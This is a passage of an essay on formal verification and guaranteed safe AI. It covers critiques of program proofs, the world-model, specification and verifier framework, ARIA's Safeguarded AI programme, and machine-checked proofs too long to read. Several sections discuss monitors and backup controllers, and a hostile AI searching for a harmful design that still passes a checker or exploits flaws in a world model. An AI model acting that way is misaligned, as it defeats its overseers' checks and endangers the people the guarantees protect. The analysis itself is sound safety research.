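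Later work has refuted part of the critics' case. The critics predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a complex real program, but in 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. Necula and Lee's packet filters also show that an unread proof can be useful.

Reading finds errors less reliably than the critics' argument requires. They mention that Alfred Kempe's faulty proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the mistake. A checker would have caught it at once if someone had put the proof into formal language. They also admit that engineers used the Reverse Cuthill-McKee numerical method for years because it worked better than the alternative, before anyone could show why. Still, they were right that a programmer can't learn from a formal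 proof what happens outside the conditions it assumes.

### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers assessing the threat doubted the report because the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, which the designers hadn't predicted.

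Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, finds no reason to think that a proof of the software would have prevented the alarm. Engineers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof shows that the program matches its specification, but not that the model fits the world, so Smith would call it a proof of "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulations can't show that the model fits the world either, because engineers build them from the same models.

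Smith illustrates the problem of intention with a program that must split a number C into factors A and B so that A × B = C. Someone proves that the program meets this specification, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to exclude 1, the program may return −1 and −14. A person can notice the mistake in the specification from a single output, but it would be harder to notice one in a machine design of several thousand pages.

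The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson as saying that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements. If she is right, proving that a program meets its requirements would not prevent most of these accidents. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, agrees that failures like the one at Thule are a proper concern, but finds a wider range of causes in the records, including carelessness. Some AI safety researchers think a proof could in principle cover events the engineers hadn't thought of, like the moonrise, but concede that such a proof would look nothing like today's program verification.

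Smith's argument only partly supports the claim that someone must understand the result. An engineer could have understood every line of the Thule software and still not have thought of the moon. The officers who rejected the alarm understood the political situation and how new the system was, and they didn't need to know how it had reached its conclusion. The episode is better evidence that people must understand the system's model of the world and the conditions in which it is used.

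### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer carried the criticism further in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm, which is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a physical machine, because knowledge of a machine's behaviour is always uncertain, like other knowledge about the physical world. He was attacking a claim by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, that people could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text.

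Fetzer rejected the social argument of De Millo and colleagues. He thought they had confused formal proofs with the sketches mathematicians publish, and that the social process only establishes which sketches correspond to real proofs.

The article provoked angry letters and some careful replies, which the logician Jon Barwise reviews in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) answered that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. They wrote that denying such models can be useful would amount to calling physical science impossible. They saw verification as a way to make very accurate but not mathematically certain predictions. Dobson and Randell blamed both sides, arguing that advocates had oversold verification and that Fetzer had treated a proof as an explanation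 of why a program works, when it is only evidence that the program works.

Barwise argues that Fetzer's opponents blurred the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it describes, while Fetzer kept the two apart, at least for computers. But Barwise sees no more reason to doubt proofs about computers than the rest of applied mathematics, and he considers models of computers better than most because people built the machines and know how they work. His defence covers the computer itself and would apply less well to a model of a city or a human body.

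Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, later offered a very short refutation of Fetzer by pointing out that a specification can be logically equivalent to "true", so that every program meets it and the proof takes a single step. This shows that people can verify a real program, but also that a successful verification may mean very little.

### Intellectual debt

In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain introduced the term *intellectual debt* for what people take on when they learn that something works before they know why. Some of these debts, like some financial ones, are worth having. Researchers repaid the debt on aspirin when they discovered how it works. Zittrain worries about debts compounding when many unexplained systems operate together.

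If nobody knows how the drugs work, doctors have to test every pair for bad interactions, which means 45 pairs for ten drugs and 4,950 for a hundred. Someone who knows the mechanisms can pick out the few pairs that are likely to interact badly.

Certified results can interfere with each other in the same way. A builder might install a heating controller that provably keeps a room above 20 degrees and a cooling controller that provably keeps it below 19. Each proof can be valid for a room with only that controller, but together the controllers run all day and meet neither specification. People could certify the pair as one system, but someone must first realise that the two affect each other. Zittrain's argument therefore covers reuse as well as side effects, and it applies more to a society that depends on thousands of unexplained results than to the use of a single one.

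### An upper limit on the chance of harm

A simple inequality shows how these criticisms relate to the case for checking. Suppose that people ask for something harmless and use an answer that the checker has accepted. If the answer does harm, at least one of four things must have happened:

- **C:** the checker made an error, and the answer doesn't meet the formal statement.
- **S:** the answer meets the statement but not the intention behind it.
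- **M:** the world model is wrong about the effects it describes.
- **U:** an effect that the model leaves out does harm.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(C) + P(S) + P(M) + P(U)

This holds whether or not the four are independent. Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal makes the first term very small. Smith's factoring program belongs to the second and the Thule radar to the third. Refrigerants that damage the ozone layer belong to the fourth if the designers' model covers only the cooling of a room.

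Suppose, for illustration, that P(S) is 5%, P(M) is 4% and P(U) is 3%, which add up to 12%. The table gives the upper limit for checkers of increasing quality.

| Chance of a checker error | Upper limit on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 12.1% |
| 0.01% | 12.01% |

The first improvement lowers the upper limit on the chance of harm by nine percentage points, and the last lowers it by less than 0.1. Even a perfect checker would leave the limit at 12%. The true chance of harm may be well below the limit, because the events can overlap and a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But improving the checker prevents only the harm that the checker's errors would have caused.

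The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much comprehension would help. If a reader who understood each result caught half of the faults in the last three groups, the limit with a 0.1% checker would fall from 12.1% to 6.1%. If the results were so far beyond people that the reader caught only one fault in twenty, the limit would fall only to 11.5%. Yudkowsky expects the second situation for the most powerful plans. People could also reduce these faults without understanding any answers, by putting the effort into the statement and the world model instead.

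The last three terms also depend on how the AI searches. Suppose one in a million of the designs that meet a statement would injure people. If someone picked an acceptable design at random, the risk would be negligible, but a hostile AI could search for a dangerous one and submit it. A human-blind system might also submit one without looking for it, for example because the statement requires the lowest cost and a design without a safety guard is cheaper.

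## Guaranteed safe AI and world models too large to audit

On the intermediate view, people have to understand the question and the world model, but they can accept an answer whose proof nobody has read. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) explains in detail how this could work. It builds on the proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro, who are also among its authors.

### Three components

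Dalrymple and colleagues use the name *guaranteed safe AI* for systems that come with a numerical guarantee of safety. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how well the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model, and supplies a certificate.

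A guarantee about outputs alone doesn't need a world model. A checker can confirm that an automatic insulin pump never exceeds a fixed dose by looking only at the doses. To confirm that the patient's blood sugar never falls dangerously low, the checker needs a world model that describes how the body responds to insulin, meals and exercise.

In the formal version, the world model takes the present state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution describes the chances correctly. The specification assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that score. For the pump, the score could be the highest probability, under any distribution in the set, that blood sugar falls too low within a year. The pump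 would qualify if the verifier showed that this score was below an agreed limit, say one in ten thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to set such limits, ideally by collective deliberation.

### What people still have to understand

This definition doesn't mention how the AI works internally, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. They don't insist on readable proofs either. The highest grade on their scale of verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to read, but they consider the grade below it sufficient for formal proofs, because people need to understand only the verifier's short code. They ask for more from the world model, which should ideally be interpretable because people have to be able to trust that it is correct.

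People now have to understand the world model instead of the AI's answer, which is easier only if the world model is simpler. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a method for playing it well, so a person can know exactly what a winning position is without understanding how a strong program reaches one. They leave how often other domains resemble chess as an empirical question.

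In medicine, the world model is often far larger than the AI's answer. One proposed use of guaranteed safe AI is a system that diagnoses diseases and recommends treatment. Its world model would have to describe human physiology, disease and the patient's surroundings, while its answer might be a single molecule with fifty atoms. A chemist would probably find it easier to study the molecule than to audit a model of the body.

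Auditing even a large model may be worth the effort because people can reuse it. Once engineers have audited a model of a power grid, they can use it to certify thousands of operating plans, whereas understanding the plans would take new work for each one. Outsiders can also read the model's assumptions and object to them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help regulators and the public, who have little say over an AI system when its developers keep their testing methods secret.

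### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if people could build it. Several levels involve *causal models*, which describe how things influence each other and can predict the results of an intervention.

| Level | World model | What people would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the AI's training | Nothing explicit |
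| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Its predictions |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models | Whether it gives enough weight to models that people made |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly written with a machine's help | Everything in the models |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | The laws and the data about starting conditions |
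| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

Only level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. At level 2, people test a learned model against theories they already have, but they don't have to read all of it. An AI-written model could belong to either level, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

Level 4 replaces much of the audit with a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues call this very ambitious because the computations would be immense. They add that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, which depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to measure. Level 5 suits claims that are true in every possible world, such as Cole's claim about the product of his two factors, but not the claim that a bridge will stand, which is false in a world with stronger winds.

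A single system can use several levels, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications, from none at level 0 to a complete encoding of everything people might want at level 7. The middle levels include hand-written rules for limited properties and specifications that an AI assembles from parts people have audited.

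Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, in settings they know well or can control. Dalrymple and colleagues think people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand for an AI that deals directly with the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or human users, in which case a machine would have to learn or write it. Suppose an AI wrote a model of a national economy in a million lines of code. An expert who checked 100 lines an hour would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and the AI might revise the model overnight.

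### Dividing the model

One way to audit a large model is to build it from modules that are each small enough for one expert to check. Scientists already do something similar when they describe a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. Each module has a contract that states what it assumes about its neighbours and what it guarantees to them. In a model of a power grid, the transformer module might assume that the incoming voltage stays within certain limits and guarantee limits on the outgoing voltage. If each module's guarantees satisfy the next one's assumptions, a computer can prove a property of the whole grid without the transformer expert having to read the weather module.

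The contracts can leave out important effects. A heatwave makes people use more electricity and also reduces the power that overhead lines can carry. The demand module and the line module could each be correct, so experts checking them would find no mistake. But if nobody had connected both to the temperature, the model would underestimate how often high demand coincides with reduced line capacity. Dalrymple and colleagues add that some AI components have no formal specification to put in a contract. They cite methods that infer the divisions and contracts automatically, but people would then have to audit what these methods infer.

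### Bounds in place of predictions

People can also avoid some of the detail by using a *sound overapproximation*, a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the verifier shows that every behaviour the model allows is safe, then the real system's behaviour is safe too, even if nobody knows exactly what the system can do. The drawback is that the verifier may reject a good plan because of a behaviour that the model allows but that never happens.

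Suppose a self-driving car must always be able to stop before a pedestrian could enter its path. The nearest pedestrian is 6 metres from the path, and braking reduces the car's speed by 5 metres per second every second. If the model limits pedestrians to 3 metres per second, the car has 2 seconds to stop and can drive at up to 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. But many people can run faster, so the model isn't sound. A limit of 15 metres per second, faster than anyone has ever run, would fix this. The car would then have 0.4 seconds to stop and could drive at only 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h.

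Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this method, which they call *nondeterminism*, for modelling human behaviour. The model defines a set of things each person might do, without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to confirm that the specification holds for all of them. They doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both highly accurate and interpretable, and note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Bounds are easier to understand, since an auditor can judge whether anyone runs faster than 15 metres per second without knowing people's motives.

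The method works less well when an AI's output affects people through their beliefs. Nobody knows a useful limit on what a reader might do after seeing a persuasive message. If the model allows everything a person could physically do, hardly any message would pass the check. If it allows less, someone has to justify the restriction with a theory of psychology. Critics have asked supporters how they would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, and the pedestrian example doesn't show how to do this.

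This also matters for human-blind systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training an AI that only proves theorems. It would learn from mathematics and computer science and know little about the outside world. But wherever its answers affect people, the world model has to cover those people, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system. The solver has to use that model to prove what follows from it, so if the model describes how passengers think, the solver is no longer human-blind. A model that contains only crude limits, such as how many people fit on a platform, reveals much less about people. Overapproximation could keep the solver nearly ignorant of human minds, though only for tasks where crude limits are enough.

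### Testing models that machines learn

A learned model may be too complicated to divide or bound by hand. At level 2, people can test it by checking how much probability it assigns to theories they already accept. For example, an epidemiologist could check whether a model of infectious disease assigns enough probability to established accounts of how measles spreads. A low probability would be a warning sign, although it might reflect a real flaw in the accepted theory.

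A good result is weaker evidence about situations that no existing theory covers, and an AI's most original answers may depend on those situations. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, describes a hypothetical delivery robot that trains mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. It then identifies a shortcut it has seldom visited as a better route. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts also use it. The example shows why tests on familiar cases can mislead. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has more data.

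Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to keep learned theories open to human inspection, which is to favour theories that a machine can translate into natural language and back with little loss. If the theory that comes back matches the original, the text must contain almost all of the theory's information. People could then read the text instead of the code.

But a successful round trip doesn't show that a human reader would understand the text correctly. If the same system translates in both directions, it could use "stable" to mean "stable for an hour", and the theory would come back unchanged while readers drew the wrong conclusion. A better test would be to have people, or a separately trained system, reconstruct the theory or predict its consequences from the text. Translation also doesn't shorten the theory, so a faithful description of a very large model might fill thousands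 of pages.

AI systems can help experts decide which parts of a world model to examine first, for example by generating surprising consequences of the model or cases in which two versions of it give different results. Supporters of the approach warn against automating the modelling completely, because an AI that made mistakes or had its own aims could then introduce errors that nobody would notice. An AI that only selects cases for review can also leave out one that would reveal an important error.

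### Monitoring and short guarantees

The world model may be wrong even after a careful audit, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest comparing its predictions with what happens while the AI system is running. If the observations don't match the predictions, a simpler backup takes over and brings the system to a safe state. A self-driving car, for example, needs such a backup because switching off its controller at full speed would be dangerous.

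In one design, the verifier only has to show that the advanced controller's next few steps leave the backup able to recover, not that the controller is safe indefinitely. Suppose a drone's backup can land it whenever the battery holds more than 20% of its charge. Before each manoeuvre, the verifier checks that the charge will stay above that level, and if it can't confirm this, the backup lands the drone at once. People need a good model of the backup and of the next few seconds, but they don't need to understand the controller's long-term plan.

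Monitoring a system that already has a guarantee is useful, though some critics find it odd, because the guarantee is derived from a model and monitoring can show that the model is wrong. A more serious problem is that monitors miss whatever their sensors don't measure and can report a deviation too late to prevent harm. Some outputs also leave no way to intervene afterward. People can take control of a drone, but they can't recall a released virus or make readers forget a published design.

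People can also limit how long a guarantee has to last. They could verify a grid controller for one day at a time, and return the grid to a safe mode if the verifier hasn't certified the next day before the current one ends. A one-day proof is easier, and the model has less time to become inaccurate. But the specification has to cover the grid's state at the end of each day. Otherwise, a controller could meet demand every day by draining the reservoirs a little further, and each daily proof would be valid until no safe plan remained.

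### How model errors accumulate

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that shows why the length of a guarantee matters. Suppose that at each of n steps, a world model that has been right so far goes wrong with probability at most ε. The model is then right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks as n grows. If the AI's behaviour provably meets the specification in the model, it meets the specification in reality with at least that probability. The table uses ε = 0.001.

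| Number of steps | Lower limit on the probability of meeting the specification |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

A guarantee of 37% would be useless for anything dangerous. To reach 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. Dividing the run into ten certified periods of 100 steps doesn't improve the total, because ten periods at about 90% each still multiply to about 37%. Shorter periods help only if people use the breaks to correct the model or detect an error before it does harm. Similarly, if a model has 1,000 modules, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an error its auditor missed, the chance that all of them are correct is about 37%.

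The true probability can be much higher than the bound, because many errors are harmless and because errors can share a cause. For example, if the only possible error is one constant that has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the model is either wrong from the start or right throughout, so a run of any length has a 99.9% chance of being faultless.

No proof provides the value of ε, so people have to estimate it from experience with the model, which mostly comes from ordinary conditions. An AI that searches for the best plan may find the places where the model is too optimistic, like the warehouse shortcut, because plans look better there than they are. An error rate measured on ordinary plans could then be much too low for the plan the AI chooses.

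### Has the problem only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach hasn't solved the problem, only "moved it around a bit". Developers still have to convince him that the world model is close enough to reality, and he would rather they spent that time working out directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't matter. He supports formal verification as one method among several but objects to exaggerated claims about it. He also thinks verification tools can't usefully handle the internal numbers of even a small modern AI model, but a verifier that examines only the AI's outputs doesn't need to analyse those numbers.

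Dalrymple and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This second argument suggests that an AI could have such a model, but the people who have to audit it might find it no easier to read than the AI's plans.

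Like Fetzer, the critic Andrew Dickson doubts proofs about physical machines. He adds that the greatest dangers from AI involve bodies and societies, which nobody can model precisely. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to look for faults in its software, but this could not guarantee a safe landing. Dickson says that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and cites an analysis that attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would only reduce the chance of failure from about 50% to 40%.

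Dickson thinks living things are much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A later project mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. He therefore doubts that anyone will soon prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. He is equally doubtful that anyone will prove that a chatbot's message won't mislead people, since the developers can't know who will read the message or how they will use it.

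Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is accurate if the temperature stays anywhere below 50. She suggests that researchers could show that a virus can't infect people by checking every pair of a viral protein and a protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. They wouldn't need to simulate a whole body. She admits that this rule would also exclude some useful gene therapies, and that the full scheme is beyond present abilities.

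Her example shows that a guarantee does not always need as much detail as Dickson asks for. But it makes a narrower claim than the one he doubts, because a DNA sequence can cause harm without building a virus that enters cells, for instance by encoding a poison. The researchers would also need a complete list of the surface proteins and a reliable way to predict which pairs interact. An incomplete list would make the model unsound, and Hatfield-Dodds stresses how much of human biology remains unknown.

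Ammann also limits the approach to domains that scientists understand well and that don't behave chaotically, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. These limits remove much of the disagreement with Dickson, who expects formal verification to keep improving software, drones and self-driving cars. But they also mean the intermediate view helps least with answers that work by changing people's minds.

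### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on these components through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple was its first director, and Ammann has since taken over. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. A successful demonstration was meant to build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

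In November 2025, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. In an interview published as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that every leading model of the previous year was more capable than he had expected. He thought that general-purpose AI would soon acquire many of the skills the team was supposed to develop, and that he would probably have rejected all the applicants. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit for modelling and proof. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

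Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, sets out the new plan as of May 2026. ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to the toolkit. Ammann cites faster AI progress and says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned funding round for physical applications, though existing projects would continue. ARIA explains there that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available.

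The new plan still relies on human understanding. Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust will depend more on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people need to understand and audit carefully. The programme is funding tools that help auditors find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, in the hope that a small team could oversee a much larger number of AI agents. She writes that how much those agents can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

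The May 2026 thesis still describes the programme's main demonstrations as goals and reports no large, fully audited world model in use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction and says that sound abstractions of physical laws are still hard to construct. Delgrange notes that methods for constructing provably correct behaviour need explicit, finite models and become impractical in open-ended settings.

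Starting with cybersecurity makes early success more likely, because engineers can read a program's code but have to infer how an economy or a body works. For the same reason, a verified firewall wouldn't show that people can audit a large model of an economy or a body. One of ARIA's existing projects comes closer to testing this. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described. ARIA says the team is working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools, but doesn't report any AI decisions certified against the models. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

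## Proofs too long for anyone to read

Mathematicians already accept theorems whose proofs nobody has read, while large audited world models are still mostly a plan. These theorems show how far people can rely on a checker when a proof is too long to follow.

### Refuting four clauses

Many of the longest proofs come from SAT solvers, which look for values that satisfy a logical formula. The formula is a list of *clauses*, and each clause requires at least one of its items to hold. This one has two variables, x and y, which can each be true or false:

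1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

If some choice of values satisfied all four clauses, that choice would be a certificate anyone could check. But clause 1 rules out making both variables false, and each of the other clauses rules out one of the remaining three choices. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable. With 6,000 variables nobody could go through the choices one by one, so a solver derives new clauses instead:

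- Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 forces y to be false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true, and the solver adds "x" as clause 5.
- Since x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true and clause 4 forces it to be false. The solver adds the *empty clause*, which has no items and so can never hold.

A derivation that ends in the empty clause is a *refutation*. It proves that no choice of values works.

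### What each line of a proof file asserts

Solvers commonly write refutations in a format called DRAT. Each line of the file adds a clause or deletes one. If some choice of values satisfied the formula before a clause was added, some choice must still satisfy it afterward. The last line adds the empty clause, which no choice of values satisfies. If every added clause meets this requirement, no choice of values satisfies the original formula.

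The DRAT file for the example has two lines, "x" and the empty clause. To confirm a line, the checker supposes that every item in the new clause is false and follows the forced values until it reaches a contradiction. It has to find the relevant clauses by itself, which takes a long time when there are millions. The LRAT format therefore adds hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

Each line gives the number of the new clause, then its items, then the earlier clauses that justify it, with a 0 at the end of each list. Variable 1 is x, so the first line means "clause 5 is x, by clauses 1 and 2", and the second means "clause 6 is empty, by clauses 5, 3 and 4". The checker only has to look up those clauses in that order, which makes it simple enough for researchers to prove correct.

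Deleting a clause is always safe, because it only removes a requirement, so if the shorter formula is unsatisfiable, the longer one is too. Some lines add clauses that don't follow from the earlier ones. For example, if no clause contains "not z", a line may add "z", because setting z to true can't violate any clause. More generally, a line may add a clause containing z if it passes a test against every clause containing "not z". For each one, the checker merges the two clauses, leaves out z and "not z", and confirms in the usual way that the merged clause follows.

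A patient person could check any single line of such a file by hand. The files are unreadable because they are so long and because the solver wrote lines that helped its search rather than lines that explain the proof to a reader.

### Colouring the Pythagorean triples

A *Pythagorean triple* is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the positive whole numbers can all be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that they can't. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

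Their formula has one variable for each number, and the variable is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses. "x₃ or x₄ or x₅" prevents the three numbers from all being blue, and "not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅" prevents them from all being red. There are 9,472 triples among the numbers up to 7,825, so the formula has 18,944 clauses. A person can understand the formula completely in a few minutes.

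The threshold depends on the seven triples in which 7,825 is the largest number. Two of them are:

625² + 7,800² = 7,825² and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825²

7,825 has to be blue if 625 and 7,800 are both red, and red if 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, so a colouring of the smaller numbers that meets both conditions leaves no colour for 7,825. The refutation shows that every acceptable colouring of the first 7,824 numbers has such a conflict, with one of the seven pairs all red and another all blue.

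The numbers up to 7,825 have more than 10^2355 colourings, so Heule and colleagues divided the search using a method called *cube-and-conquer*. A *cube* is a list of colours for a few numbers. One program chose about a million cubes that together cover every possibility, and a second program refuted each cube separately. In the four-clause example, the cubes could be "x" and "not x". Clauses 3 and 4 refute the first, and clauses 1 and 2 refute the second. A good choice of which numbers to colour first matters a great deal because it forces many other colours at once.

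The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the DRAT proof was almost 200 terabytes. The team published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. Evelyn Lamb reported in *Nature* that reconstructing and verifying it would take about 30,000 hours of processor time, or more than three years on a single processor. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, say that replaying and checking the proof takes about two days on a modern computing cluster.

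A checker that accepts the proof has shown only that the formula is unsatisfiable. Someone still has to show that the clauses correctly express the question about triples, and that any shortcuts based on symmetry are valid. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp later did this in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019). They used Coq, a *proof assistant* (a program for writing proofs that a computer can check).

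Mathematicians learned little about the triples beyond the answer. The refutation gives no shorter reason why the limit is 7,825 rather than, say, 9,000, and no limit for three colours. People learned mostly about searching, especially how to divide a hard problem into pieces that solvers can finish.

### Schur number five and the empty hexagon

A similar proof for another colouring problem is short enough to read. Issai Schur asked how far one can colour the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on without giving a, b and a + b the same colour (a and b may be equal). With two colours the limit is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Now 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

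Marijn Heule showed in *Schur Number Five* (2018) that the limit for five colours is 160. The proof takes up about two petabytes, roughly ten times as much as the one for Pythagorean triples, and it passed a checker that had itself been proved correct. Most of its steps are of the same kind as those in the two-colour proof, but there are far too many for anyone to notice a pattern in them. A reader can get through the two-colour proof in a minute and reconstruct it afterwards, but the five-colour proof gives them the number 160 and no obvious way to approach six colours.

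The *empty hexagon* problem took more human thought to put into clauses. In *Happy Ending* (2024), Heule and Manfred Scheucher proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Earlier work had found a set of 29 points without one. A SAT formula can't contain the points' exact positions, so for every three points it records only whether a path through them turns left or right. Heule and Scheucher had to show that these turns are enough to determine whether a hexagon is convex and empty.

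The formula also allows some patterns of turns that no real set of points produces, but a refutation of it still covers every real set. *Formal Verification of the Empty Hexagon Number* (Subercaseaux et al., 2024) verifies this reasoning with the proof assistant Lean. The Lean proof assumes that the formula is unsatisfiable, which a separate verified checker confirms. People did gain some understanding here, because the geometry behind the encoding is short and applies to related problems. The refutation itself took 17,300 hours of processor time and explains no more than the one for Schur's problem.

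### A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

SAT solvers work through huge numbers of cases, so their proofs are unsurprisingly long and shapeless. But a proof too long to read has also appeared for a central question in mathematics, where people had expected the answer to come with new ideas. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and it implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be.

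Alpöge released a four-page note and a library of Lean code. The library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 1,000 lines an hour, one person would need almost nine years of full-time work to read it once. He described a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages as unreadable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he later said the page count was a joke, and that the Lean proof contains a lot of obvious rubbish but still compiles.

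Alpöge does understand part of the argument. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. He says that he replaced this technique with a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He writes that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

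The communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, issued a joint statement on 21 November, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, the non-profit that develops the language, endorsed it. The statement expresses "full confidence" in the proof and lists four conditions, taken from a post on the Xena Project blog, that the proof meets:

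- Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with a file that contains only Mathlib's version.
- The proof is valid according to several checkers, including Lean's official one.

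Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of his tests of the exported proof. One checker, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. In a separate check by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, nanoda validated 1,484,729 declarations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Ipotesi di Riemann, la dimostrazione con Claude passa i test Lean*. The verified theorems include a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like it to cover.

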